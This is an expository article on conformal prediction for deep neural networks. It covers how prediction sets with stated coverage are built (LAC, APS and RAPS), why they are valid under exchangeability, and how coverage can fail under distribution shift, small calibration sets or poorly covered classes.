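# Prediction Sets from Deep Neural Networks and the Reliability of Their Stated Coverage

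## Prediction sets and the promise of coverage

A prediction set is a list of labels, or a range of values for a numerical quantity, that a machine-learning system returns for one input instead of a single answer. It comes with a stated probability of containing the true answer. For example, given a photograph of a skin lesion, an ordinary classifier might return "melanoma", while one that returns prediction sets might return "melanoma or benign mole" at 90%. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. Nominal coverage is the target level the designer chooses, written 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means 90%. Realised coverage is the share of cases in actual use, or deployment, in which the set contained the true answer.

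Conformal prediction is a family of methods that build such sets from a trained model's outputs, using labelled examples that the model did not see in training. Its guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, even with a small number of examples. It requires only that these examples and the cases in deployment be exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. When this condition fails, actual coverage can fall well below the nominal level while the system still reports 90%.

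### Why a network's confidence is not a probability

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes computes K raw numbers, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x), for each input x. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

p̂(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

The network's answer is the label with the largest softmax value, which is called the confidence. The softmax formula alone doesn't make the confidence equal to the probability that the answer is right, although people often read it that way. Softmax turns any K numbers, even the logits of an untrained network, into positive values that add up to one.

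The reading is fair only if the confidences are calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. The likely reason is that the training objective rewards a high softmax value on the correct label. Even after a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, training can still improve the score by pushing those values closer to one, whether or not results on new examples justify it. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from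 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

When a network's confidence is off, it is still usually too high, according to the broad survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but this is no longer a safe assumption for image networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three recent designs on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and found them underconfident on familiar data. One of the three, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly, with a calibration error of 0.094 (the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping predictions by confidence). An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its calibration error was only 0.038. So a user cannot infer from a network's accuracy how far off its confidence is, or in which direction.

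Engineers can correct much of this miscalibration after training. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number, chosen on held-out data, and it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But the number is fitted to that held-out data, and Hekler and colleagues found that on heavily corrupted versions of the same images, temperature scaling left another recent network, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without scaling.

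Good calibration on average also does not make a network's confidence reliable for an individual image. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, show two CIFAR-100 images on which the same network had confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. It classified one correctly, but ranked the true label 27th on the other. Yet prediction sets built from this network's softmax values had reliable coverage. At a nominal coverage of 90%, they contained the true label in about 90% of test cases. With one common way of scoring labels, this required about three labels per set on average, while 99% coverage required about 26 of the 100.

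### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, so called because it uses separate data to train the model and to set the size of the prediction sets. It has four steps.

1. Take a trained network and fix a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the label y fits the input x according to the model. Higher means a worse fit. A simple choice is one minus the softmax value of y.
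2. Collect n labelled examples that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration set. Compute the score of the true label of each.
3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold, q̂.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and admit to the set every label that scores no higher than q̂.

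With n = 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, or the second largest. If that threshold is 0.83, then under the simple score from step 1, a label enters the set when its softmax value is at least 0.17. A new photograph with softmax values of 0.55 for "fox", 0.25 for "dog", 0.12 for "wolf" and a total of 0.08 for all other labels gets the set {fox, dog}. If the network had given "fox" 0.97, the set would contain only "fox".

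The same method works when the model predicts a number. If the model predicts a temperature, the score can be the absolute difference between the predicted and true values, and the set is then every temperature within q̂ of the prediction.

The n + 1 in step 3 matters when there are few calibration examples, but hardly at all when there are hundreds. With ten examples and a 90% target, the uncorrected threshold is the score that 90% of the examples do not exceed. This is the ninth smallest score, and it gives coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%. The corrected threshold is the tenth smallest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. With eight examples, the corrected threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and the set includes every label. A useful 90% set therefore needs at least nine calibration examples,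 and a useful 99% set needs at least 99.

### The rank argument

Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, gives perhaps the plainest version of the short proof that these sets have their stated coverage. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input's true label. Nobody can compute Sₙ₊₁ at deployment, since the true label is unknown, but the proof uses only its rank among the other scores. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

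By construction, the set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which means that Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.

Now comes the one line that needs an assumption. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. Hence

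P(the set contains the true label) = k / (n + 1).

Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least (n + 1)(1 − α) and exceeds it by less than one. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

In the example with 19 calibration scores, there are 20 ranks, and the set misses the truth only when the new score ranks 19th or 20th, so coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With 500 calibration examples, coverage is 451/501, or 90.02%.

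The lower bound on coverage still holds when scores are tied, but the upper bound can fail. In the extreme case where every input and label has the same score, the threshold equals that score, so every label enters the prediction set and coverage is 100%. Breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

The proof guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs and all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. The 90% applies to the whole procedure of drawing a calibration set, setting a threshold and applying it to a new case, not to the prediction set for one particular photograph. Coverage can still vary from one calibration set to another and from one class to another.

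### Exchangeability, and the shifts that break it

Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives sampling without replacement as another case. If a hospital shuffles a fixed archive of scans and splits it into a calibration set and a test set, each draw changes what remains, so the draws depend on one another. Every order is still equally likely, so the rank argument still holds.

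Step 2 requires unseen data because the network has been fitted to the training examples. Their true labels therefore tend to get lower scores than the true label of a new input, and a threshold taken from those scores will usually be too low. The training data need not resemble the calibration data or the new case. The guarantee holds as long as the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable with each other, given the training data. A clinic can therefore take a network trained on photographs from the web, calibrate it on its own scans, and keep the guarantee for further scans of the same kind.

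Any model can be used as long as the calibration data did not help to build or choose it. In one of the textbook's exercises, someone calibrates two models on the same examples and then keeps the one with the smaller error on them. Each model had the coverage guarantee separately, but the chosen one loses it because the calibration examples helped to choose the score and the new case did not. This mistake is easy to make in practice because people often use the same held-out data to pick a model and for everything else.

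The more serious problem in deployment is that new cases may come from a different distribution than the calibration set. In the example with 19 calibration scores, a new camera might produce blurrier pictures, so that the true label's score lands in one of the top two ranks in 30% of cases instead of 10%. Coverage would then fall to 70%, but the threshold would be unchanged and the system would still report 90%. If the pictures became easier instead, actual coverage would rise above 90%, and the lists would be longer than the user needed.

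Distribution shift is any difference between the calibration data and the data encountered in deployment. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not, as when a clinic begins to see older patients but a given scan still indicates the same diagnosis with the same probability. Under label shift, class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, as when an epidemic brings in more cases of pneumonia that look like the earlier ones. Under joint shift, both the inputs and their relation to the labels may change, as when a hospital replaces its scanner and also revises its diagnostic criteria.

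### What the model has to do with it

The rank argument doesn't depend on the quality of the network, because it treats the score as a fixed function and uses only the order of its values. A badly trained network, or one with very overconfident softmax values, gets the same 90% coverage guarantee as a good one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even a score made of random noise gives valid sets. Those sets are useless, since with 1,000 classes and 90% nominal coverage, each would hold about 900 labels picked at random.

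Experiments support this. Tibshirani presents 2018 simulations by Jing Lei and colleagues, who built prediction intervals around five quite different regression methods. They ran each method over a range of good and bad settings on three kinds of synthetic data, one with heavy-tailed noise. Each simulation had 200 examples and 2,000 input variables. Coverage was almost exactly the nominal 90% throughout. The length of the intervals varied, closely following the prediction error of the underlying model.

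A poor model thus produces larger sets, but their coverage stays the same. Coverage alone is a weak test of a system, since a system can always reach the stated coverage by making its sets large enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, because it determines how small the sets can be and which inputs get the large ones.

### Origins, and why deep learning took the method up

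The idea is older than modern deep learning. In the 1940s, statisticians were using ranks to build tolerance regions, which are ranges meant to hold a stated share of a population. Conformal prediction itself goes back to work by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik in the late 1990s. In their 1998 paper, *Learning by Transduction*, they sought to attach a measure of confidence to the predictions of support vector machines, then a leading classification method. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends on only a few of the data points, called the support vectors.

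Gammerman and colleagues added the new point to the data twice, once labelled "2" and once labelled "7", and each time checked whether it became a support vector. If the order of the points carries no information, the new point is no more likely than any other to be a support vector. So if it is a support vector under the label "7", when only 5% of all the points are, then either "7" is wrong or something with a chance of one in twenty has happened. That gives "2" a confidence of 95%. They tried this on handwritten digits from the US postal service, with 800 examples for training and 100 for testing. When they used the procedure to predict the labels, it made five errors, while the ordinary support vector machine made one. They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used their own method only to measure how far to trust them, and conformal prediction still separates the two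 tasks in this way.

A 1999 version, written with Craig Saunders, put the argument in terms of p-values. A p-value here is the share of examples that look at least as odd as the new one. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the first book on the subject. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published it in 2005 as *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

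These early methods were forms of full conformal prediction, as it is now called. It uses all the data both to train the model and to set the threshold, and it preserves the symmetry by retraining the model with the new input included, once for every label the input might have. This is inconvenient for a small support vector machine, but an image network with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 training runs for every photograph. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this in 2002 with the split version, which trains the model only once. The split version cannot use the calibration examples for training, which can make the model a little worse and the sets a little larger.

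This guarantee is valuable for deep learning because it doesn't depend on what happens inside a network, and networks are expensive to train and have been hard to analyze mathematically. It also takes little extra work. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of around 500 examples and need only a few lines of code. Statisticians, led by Lei and Larry Wasserman, took up the subject in the early 2010s. Many machine learning researchers followed from about 2020, and by 2022 Tibshirani put the number of new papers in the thousands.

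## How a network's scores become a set

Designers cannot choose a score by its coverage, because calibration gives even a random score the stated coverage. They usually compare average set size instead, since at equal coverage a set of two labels is more informative than a set of twenty. A useful score should also give harder inputs larger sets, which conflicts with keeping the average small. A system that always returned the five most likely labels might well reach 90% coverage, but its sets would be as large for a clear photograph as for a blurred one.

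The three best-known scores for classification, LAC, APS and RAPS, balance these aims differently. All three start from the softmax values. The table shows their results for an image whose five labels have softmax values of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03.

| Label | Softmax value | LAC score | APS score | RAPS score (λ = 0.1, k = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
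| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

### LAC: one cut-off for every input

The score used so far, s(x, y) = 1 − p̂(y | x), is called LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier". The set includes every label whose softmax value is at least 1 − q̂. With q̂ = 0.80, a label needs a value of at least 0.20, so the set for the image in the table contains A and B.

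Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the softmax values were the true probabilities, no rule with the same coverage would produce smaller sets on average than a single cut-off on probability. Adding a label to an input's set increases the set's size by one and raises the chance that it contains the true label by that label's probability. To reach 90% coverage overall with the fewest labels, a rule should therefore add the most probable labels first, whichever input they belong to, and stop at 90%. This is equivalent to applying the same probability cut-off to every input.

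LAC's weakness has the same origin. Small sets are enough to cover easy inputs, so LAC gets most of its coverage from them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, using a 152-layer network, ResNet-152, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. At 90% nominal coverage, the LAC set contained the true label almost every time the network ranked that label first. It contained the true label 81% of the time when the network ranked it second or third, 23% of the time for ranks four to six, and never for lower ranks. The average set held between 1.5 and 3 labels in each of these groups, so the sets were bound to miss low-ranked labels, and their size gave little warning that an image was hard.

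LAC can also return an empty set. If the threshold were 0.40, a label would need a softmax value of at least 0.60, and the image in the table would get no label. Thresholds fall this low when the network is right more often than the nominal coverage requires. A network with 95% accuracy would exceed a 90% coverage target if it gave every image one label, so calibration lowers coverage by leaving the least confident images with empty sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, report such a case on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, where a network with 95.3% accuracy produced LAC sets averaging 0.91 labels, so at least 9% of the sets were empty.

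An empty set always misses the true label, so it counts towards the 10% of misses that the guarantee allows. Sadinle and colleagues offer two fixes. The quicker one fills each empty set with the classifier's top label, but this can hide real ambiguity, since some of these inputs lie between two or three classes. The slower one gives each class its own cut-off and lowers these cut-offs step by step, each time choosing the change that adds the fewest labels, until no input can get an empty set. They also point out that empty sets are a sign that the user could raise the nominal coverage.

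### APS: adding up probability down the list

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, designed adaptive prediction sets (APS) to spread coverage more evenly across inputs. They start with an idealized procedure, called an oracle, that uses the true probability of each label for a given input. It adds labels to the set from most to least likely and stops once their total probability reaches 90%. With this procedure, ambiguous inputs get larger sets than clear ones, and each input's set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true label.

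Real softmax values are not the true probabilities, so calibration has to replace the oracle's 90% with a threshold that works in practice. The APS score of a label is the sum of the softmax values down to and including its own. If y has rank r,

s(x, y) = p̂₍₁₎(x) + p̂₍₂₎(x) + … + p̂₍ᵣ₎(x),

where p̂₍₁₎ is the largest softmax value, p̂₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. With a threshold of 0.93, the image in the table gets A, B and C.

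The APS threshold of 0.93 and the LAC threshold of 0.80 are on different scales. Each is computed from calibration scores that use its own formula, so a designer who switches scores but keeps the old threshold loses the coverage guarantee.

The plain rule can produce an empty set even when the network is nearly certain. If the network gives the top label 0.97, the lowest score on the list is 0.97, which exceeds 0.93, so no label enters the set. In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by always adding the next label on the list, which would give the image in the table four labels instead of three.

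Romano and colleagues use randomisation instead. For each input they draw a number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and count only that fraction of the label's own softmax value:

s(x, y, u) = (sum of the softmax values ranked above y) + u · p̂(y | x).

Each calibration example gets its own draw of u, so this version has its own threshold. If that threshold were also 0.93, A, B and C would always enter the set, and D would enter when 0.92 + 0.05u ≤ 0.93, which happens one time in five. The image with 0.97 on its top label would get an empty set only about 4% of the time.

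Randomisation lets coverage match the target exactly, which is rarely possible otherwise because labels can only be included whole. Suppose an oracle knows that three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is 50%. The top label alone gives 60% coverage, so the oracle returns an empty set one time in six, which lowers coverage to exactly 50%. The same photograph can therefore get different sets on different runs, but they differ by at most one label, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the randomisation of little practical importance. Users who want repeatable sets can switch it off and accept slightly higher coverage.

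APS also needs values that sum to one for every input, because it treats the running total as a share of the total probability. Some networks give each label a separate value between 0 and 1 with no fixed total. If those values added up to 1.8 for one image and 0.4 for another, APS with a threshold of 0.93 would stop about halfway through the first image's total and include every label for the second. Calibration would still provide marginal coverage, but set size would no longer reflect how hard the image was. LAC uses one value at a time, so it can run without a fixed total.

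### RAPS: a penalty on long lists

APS sets become very large when there are many classes. The softmax values far down a list of 1,000 labels are tiny, and their order is mostly random. If the true labels of 5% of the calibration images lie deep in that tail, the threshold for 95% coverage has to reach almost that far, so the sets for other images include many implausible labels.

Regularised adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, add a penalty for low rank:

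s(x, y) = (APS score) + λ · max(0, r − k),

where r is the label's rank, k is the number of ranks that go free and λ is the penalty for each further rank. In the table, C pays 0.1, D pays 0.2 and E pays 0.3. Calibration raises the threshold to make up for this, and a threshold of 1.05 would still admit A, B and C. But a label at rank 50 would pay 4.8, which practically rules it out.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the scores on nine ImageNet networks at 90% nominal coverage, and realised coverage was within about 0.1 percentage points of 90% for every score and network. With ResNet-152, APS sets averaged 10.4 labels, RAPS sets 2.09 and LAC sets 1.76. Returning a fixed number of labels for every image required 2.64 labels. With Inception, an older network, APS sets averaged 88.8 labels, RAPS sets 5.24 and LAC sets 4.06.

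LAC therefore produces smaller sets, and the argument for RAPS is how it treats hard images, which depends on the penalty. When the network ranked the true label between seventh and tenth, APS covered it 63% of the time, with sets averaging 41 labels. RAPS with a light penalty (λ = 0.001, k = 5) had the same coverage with an average of 25 labels. A heavy penalty (λ = 1) limited every set to five labels, so it never covered the true label for these images. The designer has to choose λ and k using labelled data kept separate from the calibration set. The ImageNet comparison used 10,000 images for this, although about 1,000 would have been enough.

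### Temperature and overconfidence

Temperature scaling changes all three scores, so the designer must fix its divisor, T, before computing the threshold. Dabah and Tirer tested six combinations of network and dataset and found that better-calibrated probabilities gave larger APS and RAPS sets. Every network was overconfident, so calibrating it required a T above 1, which flattens the softmax values. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, T was 1.52. The average APS set grew from 5.31 labels to 9.14 and the average RAPS set from 2.88 to 4.96, while the average LAC set changed little, from 1.62 to 1.57. Coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90%.

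The image in the table shows roughly why. At T = 2 its softmax values become about 0.37, 0.25, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.09, and the top three labels add up to 0.80 instead of 0.92. The threshold also falls, since the calibration scores come from softmax values flattened in the same way, but in these experiments it did not fall far enough to offset the extra labels needed to reach a given total. An overconfident network concentrates its probability on a few labels, so the running total gets near the threshold after only a few labels and the sets stay small.

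Those short sets made coverage less even across classes. Dabah and Tirer took the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from 90% and averaged the gap. On the same CIFAR-100 network, flattening reduced that average under APS from 12.6 percentage points to 9.0. They therefore suggest adjusting temperature to trade set size against evenness, separately from its use in calibrating confidence.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found that flattening and sharpening have different effects on the size of APS and RAPS sets. The underconfident image networks that Hekler and colleagues tested would need sharpening, which would probably shrink their APS sets.

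### Set sizes from recent vision models

Most of these results come from networks trained from scratch on one benchmark. Many systems now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 17 of them. They froze each model, trained one linear layer on top, and drew the calibration and test images from the same source, so exchangeability held. (They also tested shifted data, where the scores behave differently.)

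More accurate models generally gave smaller sets. On ImageNet at 90% nominal coverage, the figures for three of the models were:

| Model | LAC set size | APS set size | RAPS set size | Worst class coverage, LAC | Worst class coverage, APS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VICReg (ResNet-50) | 4.24 | 14.22 | 5.73 | 47% | 57% |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 3.03 | 9.50 | 3.73 | 43% | 56% |
| DINOv2-G | 1.18 | 4.08 | 1.44 | 24% | 46% |

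DINOv2-G was the most accurate of the 17 models and had the smallest LAC sets, yet for its worst class those sets contained the true label only 24% of the time. Chance explains some of this, since 24% is the lowest of 1,000 class estimates, each based on a small number of images. But APS had better worst-class coverage than LAC for all 17 models, though its sets were three to six times as large. RAPS was not consistently better than LAC on worst-class coverage, but the comparison used one fixed penalty for every model.

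A network's accuracy alone doesn't predict the size of its APS sets. Fillioux and colleagues compared MetaCLIP, which learned from images paired with text, with a Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet labels. Both had about 76% accuracy and LAC sets of about 2.4 labels, but the APS sets averaged 9.4 labels for MetaCLIP and 38.8 for the Vision Transformer. LAC depends mainly on the highest-ranked labels, where the two networks were alike, while APS is sensitive to the tail of low-ranked labels. MetaCLIP also learned from far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

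### Numerical outputs

When a model predicts a number, the absolute-error score gives every input an interval of the same width. A weather model would then report the same margin for a calm day as for a stormy one. Conformalised quantile regression lets the width vary with the input by training the model to predict two quantiles, for example t_lo(x), which the true value should fall below 5% of the time, and t_hi(x), which it should fall below 95% of the time.

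A network can be trained to predict quantiles by changing only its loss. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the prediction is too low and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too high. Training therefore pushes the prediction toward a value that about one outcome in twenty exceeds.

The predicted quantiles may be wrong, so calibration corrects them. The score is the distance by which the truth falls outside the predicted range, and it is negative when the truth falls inside:

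s(x, y) = max{t_lo(x) − y, y − t_hi(x)}.

The prediction set is the interval from t_lo(x) − q̂ to t_hi(x) + q̂. If the model predicts 12 to 18 degrees and q̂ is 1, the interval is 11 to 19. If the raw ranges were too wide, q̂ is negative and the interval shrinks. Angelopoulos and Bates think this is often the best method for numerical outputs, particularly when the designer knows the nominal coverage before training.

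### What full conformal prediction gains over splitting

Full conformal prediction does not need to set aside data for calibration, but it must refit the model for every candidate label. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, made this practical on ImageNet by freezing CLIP, a large vision-language model, and refitting only a linear classifier on top. They estimate that refitting the classifier with ordinary training would take about 500 seconds per image. They cut this to 0.33 seconds with a formula that updates the classifier for one added example.

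A pruning step cut the time to about 0.03 seconds. CLIP can score a label from its name alone, so a conformal predictor that needs little compute first discards labels that clearly do not fit, using 0.5 percentage points of the 10% error allowance. Full conformal prediction then tests the remaining labels with the other 9.5 points. Either stage can discard the true label, but their error rates add up to at most 10%.

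Across 11 datasets, with an average of 16 labelled images per class, full and split conformal prediction both averaged 2.2 labels per set at 90% nominal coverage. The full version had a smaller median set size (1.8 against 2.1) and returned a single label for 69% of images, compared with 64% for the split version. This comparison understates the benefit of using all the data, because the split version was trained with a slower but better method. When both used the faster method, the split sets averaged 2.7 labels. Realised coverage was also steadier with the full version, reaching at least 89.5% in 78% of runs, compared with 71% for the split version.

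The gains are not uniform. Full conformal prediction produced larger sets for uncertain images, and on ImageNet at 95% the pruned version averaged 5.7 labels per set, compared with 4.2 for splitting. With only four examples per class, its coverage fell to 88.2%. The fast update treats the new image slightly differently from the calibration images, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to it. But recomputing the classifier in full gave almost the same shortfall, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu do not explain it.

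### Training a network to give small sets

All of these methods leave the training objective unchanged, and the ordinary objective does not account for set size. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, proposed conformal training, which simulates calibration during training. It splits each small batch of training examples in two, computes a threshold on the first half and builds prediction sets for the second. It then adjusts the network to make those sets smaller.

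Training needs quantities that change smoothly with the network's weights, but a label is either in a set or out of it. Stutz and colleagues therefore give each label a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which rises steeply as its score passes the threshold, and replace the sorting of scores with a smooth approximation. The sum of the memberships approximates set size, and the loss is the amount by which this sum exceeds one, so single-label sets are not penalized.

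These approximations carry no coverage guarantee, but the final prediction sets do. The designer discards the thresholds used during training, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on fresh calibration data, which provides the guarantee. Stutz and colleagues found that the resulting sets were consistently smaller on average than those from standard training.

The main drawback is that the method requires retraining the network, so it can't be used on a model available only through its outputs. It also adds settings to tune, including the steepness of the membership function and the weight on set size. High coverage requires large batches. A useful 99% threshold needs at least 99 examples, so a batch split in half should hold about 200. The penalty applies to sets at one chosen error level, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) states, so a network tuned for 99% coverage may not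 give the smallest sets at 90%.

Later work has removed some of the approximations. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) computes exactly how the threshold changes with the network's weights, and takes negligibly more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) learns the threshold alongside the network. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) drops the soft sets and gives more weight to training examples whose true label ranks low, because the average rank of the true label limits the average set size. Its sets were 21% smaller on average than those of earlier conformal training methods.

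A loss on average size has the same weakness as LAC, since a network can most easily lower the average by shortening its sets on easy inputs. Stutz and colleagues let the designer weight the loss by class or penalise particular confusions. In a skin-disease system, for example, the designer could favour shorter sets for low-risk conditions and accept longer ones for dangerous conditions.

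## What the guarantee leaves open when the data do not change

If a hospital's new scans come from the same source as its calibration scans, the 90% guarantee holds, but only on average. The threshold the hospital computed may give coverage above or below 90%, and coverage may be far lower for patients with one disease than for patients with another. No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every patient.

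### One threshold, used many times

Marginal coverage is an average over calibration sets, but the hospital draws one set, computes one threshold q̂ and applies it to thousands of patients. Those patients depend on the coverage of that one threshold, and the distribution of this coverage across calibration sets has an exact formula.

Let F(t) be the probability that the true label of a new input scores at most t. The coverage of the threshold q̂ is then F(q̂). Assume that the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. This assumption is slightly stronger than exchangeability and rules out ties.

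1. Replace each calibration score Sᵢ by Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ). Each Uᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the network and the score.
2. F preserves order, and q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score. So F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
3. The k-th smallest number is at most t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most t. Each has probability t of being so, which gives

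P(coverage ≤ t) = Σ C(n, j) tʲ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n.

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the value that the rank argument gave, and its variance is k(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)]. The spread shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. At 90% nominal coverage the formula gives:

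| Calibration examples | Rank k of the threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance of coverage below 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11.2% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.95 | under 0.001% |

In *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) argue that medical researchers overlook how much coverage can vary from one calibration set to another. Researchers often advertise that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which is attractive where labelled data are scarce. But the guarantee applies to average coverage over many calibrations on fresh data, and real clinics calibrate once or rarely.

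They tested this with a network that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. They trained the network on 10,000 images, split part of the remaining data into many small calibration sets, and measured the coverage of each resulting threshold on the rest. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory predicts. But with ten images per calibration set, 19% of the thresholds had coverage below 85%, close to the 19.7% in the table. This shortfall disappeared only when each set had 200 images.

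Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for a single calibration set exist, but consider them informative only when the set is very large. Whether it must be that large depends on how much of a shortfall in coverage the clinic can tolerate. By the Beta formula, the clinic can be 98.5% sure of at least 85% coverage with 200 images, but needs about 2,500 to be 95% sure of at least 89%.

A clinic with few calibration images can also get a firmer guarantee by choosing a stricter threshold, but its prediction sets will be larger. Suppose it has 100 calibration images and wants to be 95% sure that coverage is at least 90%. The standard recipe sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score, which doesn't provide this assurance. Based on the Beta distribution of coverage, the clinic should use the 96th smallest score instead, which raises average coverage to 95%. The clinic would need at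 least 29 calibration images for the same assurance, and with exactly 29 the threshold is the largest score.

Vovk published a simpler bound in 2012. With probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²), the coverage of the single threshold is at least 1 − α − γ. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short proof and a sharper version whose error shrinks as α gets smaller. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the coverage of a 90% threshold is at least 86.1% by Vovk's bound and 87.2% by Duchi's, while the exact figure is about 88.3%. Both bounds are cautious for a single threshold, but the same reasoning works for thresholds that vary with the input, where the Beta formula no longer applies.

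All of this concerns split conformal prediction. Barber notes in the lecture *Distribution-free inference* that no such guarantee is possible for full conformal prediction without further assumptions. Mathematicians have constructed cases in which its coverage varies greatly from one data set to the next, though Duchi regards it as an open question whether this matters in practice. In the ImageNet-scale experiments by Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, however, their full version was steadier than the split version.

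Even with a high-probability guarantee, conformal prediction is used to find a limit that achieves a chosen frequency. An engineer who must certify a robot has a different problem, because the safety limit is already fixed and the unknown is how often the robot stays within it. Coppola and Espinosa, in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that recent work in control engineering confused the two problems, and that its safety certificates are invalid as a result. They recommend the classical method, which counts failures in independent trials and puts a confidence interval around the failure rate.

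### Classes and groups that the average hides

A large calibration set removes most of the chance variation in coverage, but it does not help a class that the pooled threshold covers poorly. If melanomas make up 5% of the photographs at a skin clinic, a system that covered 94.7% of the other cases and none of the melanomas would still reach 90% overall. Real systems show milder forms of this problem. The most accurate vision model that Fillioux and colleagues tested had 24% coverage on its worst class.

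The direct remedy is to calibrate each class separately, a method called Mondrian calibration after Piet Mondrian's grid paintings. The designer groups the calibration examples by true label and computes a threshold q̂_y for each class y. The prediction set for a new input x then includes every label y for which s(x, y) ≤ q̂_y.

The method doesn't need to know the true class of the new input, because it compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label. If the true class is melanoma, the set contains melanoma exactly when its score is no larger than the melanoma threshold. This happens with probability at least 90%, by the rank argument applied to the melanomas alone.

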